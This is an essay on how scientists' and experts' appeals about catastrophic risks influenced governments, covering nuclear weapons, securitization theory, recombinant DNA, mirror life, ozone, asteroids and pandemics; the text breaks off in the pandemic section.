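The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 led to the Pugwash conferences, though no government renounced war because of it. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended the first conference, in the Canadian village of Pugwash, in July 1957. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that national groups later hosted the meetings, each with its own methods and funding, and that the conferences existed alongside mass movements such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Russell also founded the Committee of 100, which defended civil disobedience. The scientists' influence is hard to separate from that of the protesters, since some people belonged to both groups.

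In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He gave it to the UN Secretary-General in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, and the total later reached about 11,000, from 49 countries. President Eisenhower suggested that there was an organisation behind the petition. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee ordered Pauling to say who had helped him collect the signatures, and he refused.

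The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force on 10 October, the day the Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize, and the timing encouraged people to credit him with the treaty.

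Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the 1963 test ban treaty to Linus Pauling and two protest groups, Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, rather than to arms controllers inside the government. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so he had no obvious reason to underrate them. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) makes a similar case for the influence of popular protest across many countries.

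Other historians describe the experts' role differently. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), stresses private contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, at Pugwash and elsewhere, that gave Soviet scientists arguments they could take to their own leaders. Benjamin Greene, in a 2007 book on Eisenhower and the test ban, gives more weight to the science advisers Eisenhower appointed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. These advisers, who worked inside the government rather than appealing to it from outside, persuaded him that a ban might be verifiable, which the weapons laboratories had denied. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), gives scientists little role and treats the treaty mainly as part of a settlement between the great powers that would keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons.

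Events also pushed governments towards a ban. In April 1954, a month after the Bikini test that harmed the Japanese fishermen, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, three years before Pauling's petition. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev and made them more willing to compromise, but they still could not agree on a complete ban. In 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Tests in the air could be detected from outside the country, so the treaty covered only tests that could be verified without inspectors, which was less than Pauling had asked for.

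Eisenhower had proposed almost the same partial ban in April 1959, and Khrushchev had turned it down. This counts against explaining the treaty only by pressure from Western scientists or protesters, because the United States was willing to accept a ban four years earlier. The change by 1963 was mostly on the Soviet side, and the Cuban missile crisis and the quarrel with China are at least as plausible as Western pressure in explaining it.

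The treaty reduced the danger from radioactive fallout. Bomb tests had almost doubled the carbon-14 in the northern atmosphere by the early 1960s, and the level then began to fall. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years, but on a far smaller scale. The treaty did much less to reduce the risk of nuclear war, which had worried Russell and Einstein. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the American stockpile grew until 1967.

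### Nuclear winter

On 23 December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science* on how nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for months. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors would fall to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons could cause severe cooling if the bombs hit cities.

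Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, at the end of October, before the journal published them. In *Foreign Affairs* he argued that if there was a threshold above which a war would bring on the cold, governments should cut their arsenals below it. He put the threshold very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, when the world had about 60,000. The demand was unusually checkable for an appeal about human survival, and it relied on a finding that was unusually new. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a better climate model, found much milder cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn. They still thought the effects could be disastrous, especially for food, but saw no clear threshold on which to base a limit.

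The Pentagon reported on nuclear winter in March 1985, as Congress had required. It accepted that the effect might be real, and used it to support deterrence and planned missile defences, both of which Ronald Reagan already favoured. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Lawrence Badash finds little sign that the science altered American nuclear strategy.

The evidence from Moscow is better. Mikhail Gorbachev said in an interview in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He had the power to decide, and in 1987 he and Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. But a recollection from thirteen years later is weak evidence of cause, and Gorbachev had other reasons, including a failing economy and the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Reagan had also proposed eliminating the same missiles in November 1981, two years before five atmospheric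 scientists published the nuclear winter study. The world's stock of warheads peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 and has since fallen to roughly 12,000. Nobody knows how much the study contributed to that fall, but Gorbachev's remark suggests that it had some effect.

### Four retired statesmen

On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published "A World Free of Nuclear Weapons", by George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn. Shultz and Kissinger had been Republican secretaries of state, Perry had been Bill Clinton's defence secretary, and Nunn had chaired the Senate's armed services committee as a Democrat. They wrote that relying on nuclear weapons for deterrence was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective", and asked the United States to lead the way to abolition. They proposed steps including deep cuts in all nuclear forces, ratification of a complete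 test ban and an end to the production of bomb material.

Disarmament campaigners had heard all of this before, but not from these four men. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In Prague on 5 April 2009 Obama committed the United States to seeking such a world, though he added that it might not arrive in his lifetime. He received the four men at the White House that May and said that nobody would accuse them of being dreamers, which was why their names were useful to him. Philip Taubman, whose book *The Partnership* (2012) follows the four men and the physicist Sidney Drell, gives them much of the credit for making abolition politically respectable again.

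However, Obama had written sympathetically about campus campaigns against nuclear weapons as a student in 1983, and had worked on securing weapons in the former Soviet Union as a senator. The article probably did more to make his position safer to hold than to persuade him of it.

New START, which Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty it replaced was due to expire in December 2009, so any president would have had to negotiate something or let inspections lapse. Russia was already slightly under the new warhead limit when the treaty took effect in February 2011. To win votes in the Senate, Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the American weapons complex. The four statesmen had called for more money for the weapons laboratories in January 2010. A year earlier, Darwin BondGraham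 and Will Parrish had warned in "Anti-nuclear Nuclearism" that talk of abolition would help the United States keep its own weapons while denying them to others. The Senate has still not ratified the complete test ban, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

### The Clock, the laureates and the UN panel

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight on 27 January 2026, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) puts the next announcement in January 2027. According to the *Bulletin*'s *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, the artist Martyl Langsdorf chose the first setting, seven minutes to midnight in 1947, because it looked right on the magazine's cover.

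The Doomsday Clock is extremely good at getting attention. *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, a hostile commentary in The Dispatch, lists headlines from CNN, the Associated Press and the New York Times and calls the Clock "an amazingly successful public relations stunt". Evidence that it influences policy is much harder to find. Vuori's *A Timely Prophet?* (2010) traces the Clock's resets as a long series of attempts to present nuclear weapons as a threat to the whole world. It concludes that a symbol can help or hinder such an attempt, but that it is hard to see how images could succeed without words and institutions to anchor them. A more recent study, described in Discover Magazine's *The Doomsday Clock's Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being*, compared the Clock with people's mental and physical health, but it shows only a correlation and does not concern government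 decisions.

The Clock's setters are gloomy about their influence. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), they wrote that they had warned of the danger a year earlier and that Russia, China, the United States and others had become more aggressive instead of heeding them. The Clock is also a poor measure of the fifth level of effect. It stands far closer to midnight than in 1986, when there were nearly six times as many warheads, partly because its setters now also consider climate change, biology and AI. They moved it back to 17 minutes in 1991 after Washington and Moscow had signed an arms treaty, so the change reflected what governments had already done.

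The most prominent recent appeal came from a Nobel Laureate Assembly in Chicago on 14 to 16 July 2025, eighty years after the first atomic test. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross initiated the assembly after a 2024 declaration at Mainau, Germany, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). CBS News (2025) reported that Gross reminded the audience of an earlier Mainau declaration, which Werner Heisenberg and Max Born signed in 1955. About 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts took part, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). UChicago News attributed the declaration to 13 laureates and 40 experts and counted 13 calls to action, while the assembly's own site refers to 14 recommendations.

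According to the Atomic Photographers Guild (2025), their demands included a moratorium on nuclear tests and a new arms control framework for the United States, Russia and China. Karen Hallberg, the secretary general of Pugwash, told Physics Today that the recommended actions were "urgent and realistic", but that only abolition would remove the danger. Six months later, the Doomsday Clock's setters wrote that the American government might be considering a return to explosive testing. A second assembly, on AI and nuclear war, met in Castel Gandolfo and Rome in July 2026. APLN (2026), a network of nuclear policy specialists in the Asia-Pacific region, sent four members. So far the assemblies have only attracted attention.

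There is stronger evidence that a much less famous group of scientists influenced governments. In 2023 the scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for the states that join it, recommended a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war. Their co-chair, the physicist Zia Mian, described the proposal in Global Issues' *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). They wanted the study to cover climatic, environmental, physical and social effects "in the weeks to decades following nuclear war". On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel to examine much the same effects "in the days, weeks and decades following a nuclear war", according to the resolution quoted in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The panel followed the recommendation and the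 wording nearly matches, which is about as close to proof of influence as the study of appeals offers. It helped that governments that had joined the treaty had appointed the advisers and were waiting for their report.

Ireland and New Zealand proposed the resolution, and 144 countries supported it, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Among the nuclear-armed states, only China voted in favour. France, Russia and the United Kingdom cast the only votes against, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. The panel has 21 members and first met in September 2025. One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, said he hopes "to influence nuclear states" in The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched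 with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027. The last UN study of this kind dates from 1988, according to the United Nations, and followed the debate on nuclear winter. The advisers have therefore obtained an official inquiry and a little money for it, but the three governments that voted against it own nearly half the world's warheads, nearly all of them Russian.

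### How a danger becomes a security matter

In the 1990s, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, developed securitization theory to explain why governments accept some dangers as emergencies and not others. In their view, an issue becomes a security matter only when someone presents it as an immediate threat to the survival of something valuable, which they call the referent object. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that this takes the issue out of ordinary politics and its usual rules.

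Kennedy's television address of 22 October 1962 is a clear example of securitization. Kennedy was the securitizing actor, the United States and its allies were the referent object, and Soviet missiles in Cuba were the threat. He proposed an extraordinary measure, a naval blockade. The speech itself was only a securitizing move, and the securitization succeeded because his audience, the American public and allied governments, accepted that the threat justified the blockade.

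Macrosecuritization follows the same steps, but what is presented as threatened is larger, such as a civilisation or all of humanity. Russell attempted this in 1955, when he presented the hydrogen bomb as a threat to the species and the renunciation of war as the solution. His difficulty was finding an audience. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the Copenhagen School's earlier argument that such claims are rarer at the global level because it is hard to find anyone there to accept them. Humanity has no single leader or electorate, so in practice the audience is a few governments, each responsible for its own country.

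In a doctoral dissertation finished shortly before his death in 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that the great powers decide together whether the world treats something as a threat to humanity, and that their leaders hear two competing stories. In one, the weapon threatens everybody and the remedy is mutual restraint. In the other, the threat is a rival state that might get the weapon first, and the remedy is to stay ahead. When the second story prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the weapon, and the great powers fail to act together. Sears expected the outcome to depend on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the domestic groups promoting each story, and the leaders' own beliefs.

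Nathan Sears examined about ten cases. According to *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by the Cambridge existential risk researcher Belfield (2023), Sears thought the great powers had agreed on threats including nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on others, including international control of atomic energy, nuclear prohibition, climate change and AI.

The failure to agree on international control of atomic weapons in 1946 fits the theory best. Franck's group and Oppenheimer presented the bomb as a danger to humanity, while Truman and Stalin treated it as a matter of national security. The balance of power was also shifting quickly because only one side had the bomb. But the split between the two views was less clear than the theory suggests, since Franck's group had argued largely from the safety of American cities.

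The test ban is harder for Sears to explain. The great powers agreed to it within a year of their most dangerous confrontation, but if Trachtenberg is right, they did so because it would restrain West Germany and perhaps China. In that case, their views of their own national interests happened to favour the same treaty. Nuclear winter does not look like much of a success either, at least in Washington, where the Pentagon used a finding about the fate of humanity in its case for missile defence. The four statesmen argued from American security, and got further than the laureates have since with their appeal to humanity. Sears would have predicted the later collapse of New START after years of worsening relations and war in Ukraine.

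Belfield also questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a success, since the Soviet Union joined it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He thinks Sears overlooked a good example of agreement, the limits on missile defences. Sears defined failure to include an inadequate response by states, so failures leave the danger in place by definition. Researchers can still test his claim that rivalry causes the failures, but only if they judge rivalry and failure separately.

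The four episodes are consistent with a more modest version of the theory. Governments restrained nuclear weapons when each also saw restraint as being in its own interest. Language about humanity helped mainly when it changed their view of that interest, as it may have done with Gorbachev. Lewis-Jones, who favours abolition, similarly thinks the survival of humanity will become a guiding aim of policy only if states come to see it as part of their national security.

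### Lock-in and time

By 1955 experts knew far more about the danger than Franck had ten years earlier, but governments found it far harder to act. Rendall (2026), in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, uses the history of the bomb to explain why. When scientists invented it, political leaders did not agree that it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered giving up the bomb. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armies, alliances and strategies depended on the weapons, which made them hard to give up. Students of technology call this the Collingridge dilemma: by the time people are sure of a technology's effects, it is no longer easy to control. Rabitz, writing about international rules for new technologies, also expects uncertainty to block cooperation at first and entrenchment to limit it later.

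Rendall adds a reason why no later generation repairs the mistake. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. If, for illustration, deterrence had a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a leader in office for five years would face a risk of about 2.5 per cent and enjoy all the benefits of peace in the meantime. The risk would be about 39 per cent over a century and 92 per cent over five centuries. Each generation can reasonably judge the gamble worth taking, although most of the expected harm falls on people not yet born. Cold War surveys suggest that people were less calculating than this. Many Americans thought a nuclear war quite likely to kill them but did not name it among the country's main problems, because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

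If Rendall is right, the best time for an appeal is before governments have built anything around the technology, which is also when experts can prove the least. The Franck Report came early enough, but secrecy kept it from the public, and it was finished only about eight weeks before Hiroshima. Rendall's account is weaker at explaining the large cuts after 1986, when governments took only a few years to scrap weapons that had seemed permanent. Those cuts stopped well short of zero, though, and lock-in is easiest to see in the arsenals that remain.

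Uchaev and Kvartalnov, who teach at MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains Russian diplomats, consider that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed, which contradicts Sears. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), they argue that the obstacle lies in how governments think about time. In their view, a state presents itself as something that will continue indefinitely, so anyone who says that humanity's time may run out is also questioning the system of sovereign states. Officials resist by "eternalizing" the danger, which means coming to regard it as something humanity can live with for ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this pattern in the talks on atomic control in the 1940s and again in the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

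The idea of "eternalizing" helps explain the treaties that governments did sign. The test ban and New START made nuclear weapons cleaner to test and easier to count, which made keeping them more comfortable. By saying that abolition might not come in his lifetime, Obama could adopt the experts' goal without setting a date. But the idea is hard to disprove, because officials who manage a danger step by step behave the same way whether they believe it is permanent or think small steps are all they can get.

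### Who speaks for humanity

Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, wanted governments to treat human survival as a security matter and proposed a framework for security policy that would protect humankind as a whole. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, an article in the same journal, welcome his attempt to say what security means here but worry about the word's history. States developed the language of survival and emergency to justify exceptional powers against enemies. Applied to the whole planet, that language could justify exceptional powers over everybody, and somebody would have to decide who counts as humanity and what protecting it requires. Hobson and Corry expect the strongest states to decide, and to mistake their own interests for those of the species.

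They are also uneasy about applying emergency language to risks. A threat is direct and close, like the missiles in Cuba, but a risk may be distant and uncertain, and any number of conditions might one day contribute to a catastrophe. They cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, in which he considers constant surveillance of the entire population as a way to prevent anyone from using a civilisation-destroying technology.

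The Baruch Plan illustrates their argument about securitization better than any example they use. Baruch spoke of saving the world from fear, but his plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb while the United States kept its own until it was satisfied with the controls. Gromyko noticed this imbalance. BondGraham and Parrish suspected the four statesmen of something similar.

Sears could have replied that he had seen the danger, since he warned in 2020 that treating threats to humanity as national security matters could make them worse. The extraordinary measures he had in mind were mainly limits that great powers place on themselves. In a message to Belfield that September, he admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" to create a single humanity, and he asked who defines humanity and for what ends. The nuclear record supports part of this reply.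 Governments pursued arms races and atmospheric testing to protect their nations, and the treaties that followed limited the most powerful states more than anyone else.

That reply works better for treaties between equals than for arrangements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Sears counted among the successes. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bans every other member from having them. It requires the five to negotiate towards disarmament but sets no deadline. Its defenders can say it has probably kept the number of nuclear states to nine, which makes everyone safer. The members without weapons have heard that argument for more than half a century, and many have now joined the prohibition treaty whose scientific advisers asked for the UN panel.

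## Case histories: gene technology, ozone, asteroids, pandemics and the environment

Nuclear weapons are an unusually hard subject for an appeal because the governments receiving it own the weapons and rely on them. Experts have also warned about dangers that few governments wanted to keep, including laboratory accidents, gases from spray cans, asteroids and new diseases. Official bodies responded to the warnings about gene technology, ozone and asteroids with measures close to those the experts had requested. Warnings about pandemics and the environment had much less effect.

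| Case | Who warned | What they asked | What governments did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 scientists led by Paul Berg | A pause in some experiments; a US committee to write guidelines | US guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| Mirror life, 2024 (a recent parallel) | 38 scientists | Nobody should create mirror organisms | US ban on federal funding, July 2026 | 19 months |
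| Ozone, 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | An end to releases of CFCs | US ban on most CFC spray cans, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 4 and 13 years |
| Asteroids, 2008 | Association of Space Explorers | Three international bodies, for warning, planning and authorisation | Two of the three, 2013 | 5 years |
| Pandemics, 2019 | Global Preparedness Monitoring Board | More money, stronger health systems, better coordination | Little before Covid-19; a pandemic agreement in 2025, without a crucial annex | Nearly 6 years to an incomplete text |
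| Environment, 1992 and 2017 | About 1,700 scientists, then 15,364 | Broad changes in energy, farming, consumption and population | No known measure in response | No result to date |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA molecules, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such combinations as they multiplied. Some of their colleagues worried that a bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin, or DNA from a tumour virus, might infect people. Sundaram recounts that they had no evidence of harm and thought direct harm unlikely.

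Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that this would delay some worthwhile research and might end some of it. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

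NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and that researchers should use bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The committee first met the day after the conference ended, and in June 1976 NIH issued the guidelines, which bound everyone who received its money. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause until then.

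Few appeals have had effects that are so easy to trace. The official whom Berg's group had named created the committee they wanted, which then wrote the guidelines they had asked for. NIH would probably not have acted in 1974 without the letter. But Berg's group had unusual advantages. They were mostly asking themselves and their colleagues to stop, and the agency they appealed to funded much of the work and could attach conditions to that funding without a new law. Congress, which could have regulated private companies too, considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 and passed none.

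Nobody can show that the guidelines reduced a danger, because the danger may have been very small. No epidemic came from the new organisms, and NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978. Sundaram also reports criticism of the guest list, which included a few lawyers and only one bioethicist, and asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, unrestrained by the Asilomar rules.

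Virologists similarly suspended certain bird flu experiments for 60 days in 2012, after two teams found that they could make the virus more transmissible, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The virologists later extended the pause to about a year, and the American government wrote a series of policies on such research.

### Mirror life

The December 2024 warning was about mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules have two possible forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things generally use only one. Their amino acids, for example, are almost all left-handed, and their sugars right-handed. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Immune systems, and the viruses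 and predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise natural bacteria, so mirror bacteria might escape them all. Most antibiotics would probably fail too. The bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

Thirty-eight scientists from nine countries, including China, India and the United States, published the warning in *Science*, together with a detailed technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, several of the scientists had tried to create mirror life before deciding against it, so like Berg's group they were giving up work of their own.

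Scientists had described the same danger from mirror life in *Science* in 1992, with little result. As late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work. The 1992 scientists had asked only that anyone making such life first consider the matter in detail, which gave funders no specific rule to adopt. The 2024 group asked for a prohibition and supported it with a thorough risk assessment. The technology had also come closer, and Ireland reports an estimate that it is 10 to 30 years away.

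Most official bodies have responded with meetings and advice. The UK Government (2025) published the views of an expert roundtable, noting that they were not government policy. The participants wanted a clear distinction between organisms that can reproduce and single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs. Britain's main research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium as a precaution. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, wrote that international guardrails should exist well before mirror life becomes possible.

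The United States went further. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways. According to a footnote, this "includes creation of mirror organisms". An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The time between the warning and the ban was slightly shorter than the time between Berg's letter and the NIH guidelines.

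The warning probably led to that footnote, although no published document proves it and the policy does not mention the 38 scientists. The policy carries out an executive order of May 2025 on gain-of-function research, which had become a political issue because many people blamed a laboratory for Covid-19. The order lists the same seven outcomes but not mirror organisms, so somebody added mirror organisms in the following 14 months, when the 2024 warning was by far the best-known source of concern about them. The scientists had a proposed prohibition ready when the White House was drawing up a list of research to prohibit. Political scientists call such an opportunity a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

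The ban has large gaps. It applies only to federal money, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take further legislation. The footnote covers only the creation of whole organisms, and experts disagree about the earlier steps. Some would forbid mirror ribosomes, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins, while others think they would make drugs easier to manufacture. At a Geneva meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that American microbiologists objected that the policy's broad categories would hamper work on infectious diseases, but the statement it quotes does not mention mirror organisms.

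The science is also unsettled. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity researcher in London, told Ireland that somebody should now test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, and he thought the test would not be hard. An international group is drafting policy recommendations, and its four chairs include the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Many officials have probably still not heard of the subject. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), written that November, is an introduction for those who might come across mirror life in a briefing.

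### The ozone layer and epistemic communities

In June 1974, a month before Berg's letter, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. That September they called for an end to CFC releases. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, but most of Europe did much less.

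In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required those countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and provided money to help poorer countries follow. Governments have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the controlled substances. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Of the appeals described here, the one on ozone was followed by the clearest measured fall in a danger.

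The political scientist Peter Haas used the protocol to develop the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and whom governments consult. In a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, he required members to share values, ways of judging evidence and a practical aim, as well as agreeing about facts. Haas expected these networks to have most influence when officials face a technical problem and do not know what their country stands to gain or lose. The officials ask the experts, who explain the danger and propose policies. Some of the experts, or officials who share their views, then take permanent posts in ministries and international organisations. When this happens in several countries, their governments begin to want similar things.

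Haas found a community of this kind among atmospheric scientists and officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and the UN's environment programme. They argued for deep cuts, defended that position when other members of the Reagan administration attacked it, and gave foreign delegations the same scientific findings. If Haas is right, most of the influence came from the 13 years of work inside and around governments that followed Molina and Rowland's public warning.

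Critics give more weight to industry and costs. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, backed international limits in September 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. In "There's Money in the Air" (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that the company stood to gain, because it already faced restrictions at home that its European competitors had escaped, and a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes. In a 1994 comparison of countries, Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta found that governments tended to push for controls when they expected serious damage and low costs. Cass Sunstein, in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007), cites American government estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion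 even if no other country joined.

These figures support Haas more than they seem to. Officials could not have produced them without the chemists, because nobody can see that a spray can used in Ohio will contribute to a cancer decades later. The experts therefore helped to determine what the government believed its interests were. The history of the substitutes also suggests that they were not the starting point. DuPont largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when it no longer expected much regulation, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. When it accepted limits, it still had no substitutes ready for most CFCs.

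Economic interests better explain why governments disagreed. British and French officials could read the same papers as the Americans but resisted deep cuts until 1987, and both countries had large CFC producers. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), also doubts that scientific agreement produced the treaty, since much remained uncertain in 1987. She gives more credit to the people who interpreted the findings for negotiators. Most plausibly, scientists showed officials the damage, and the prospect of affordable substitutes made it possible for governments to act.

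Even the ozone hole's effect on the Montreal Protocol is hard to judge. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had yet established its cause. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The hole may still have alarmed ministers, and its effect after the signing was clearer. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

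### Asteroids

The Association of Space Explorers is a society of people who have flown in space. In September 2008 its panel on asteroids, led by the former Apollo astronaut Russell Schweickart, published *Asteroid Threats: A Call for Global Response*. The panel asked for three international bodies: a network to track asteroids and issue warnings, a group to plan deflection missions, and a group to authorise and oversee those missions. The association took its proposal to the UN committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, which had set up a team on the subject in 2001.

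In February 2013 a UN subcommittee recommended an International Asteroid Warning Network and a Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, and the General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December. Both bodies do much of what the astronauts had asked for, and their names are very similar to the ones the astronauts used. This is strong evidence that the UN drew on the astronauts' proposals, because the UN team might have proposed something similar anyway, but probably not in nearly the same words.

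On 15 February 2013, while the subcommittee was in session, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured some 1,500 people, many of them cut by broken glass. The UN team had drafted its recommendations before the explosion, so Chelyabinsk did not prompt the proposal that the General Assembly later voted on, but it may have helped the proposal through its last stages.

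Governments did not create the authorising body. It would have had the most politically difficult job, because a deflection that only partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another. The warning network and the planning group can only advise, and depend on what their members contribute. The network issued its first notice of a possible impact in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 per cent, then fell almost to zero after further observations.

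Most progress against the asteroid danger came from an earlier expert proposal and American funding rather than from the appeal of 2008. Astronomers proposed a survey of near-Earth asteroids in 1992, and two years later fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, which powerfully illustrated the danger. In 1998 Congress asked NASA, the American space agency, to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers reached that goal by about 2011. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

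### Pandemics

The World Health Organization and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In its first report, *A World at Risk* (18 September 2019), the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It listed seven actions for governments and international bodies, including more investment in preparedness and better coordination at the UN, and gave indicators of progress for September 2020.

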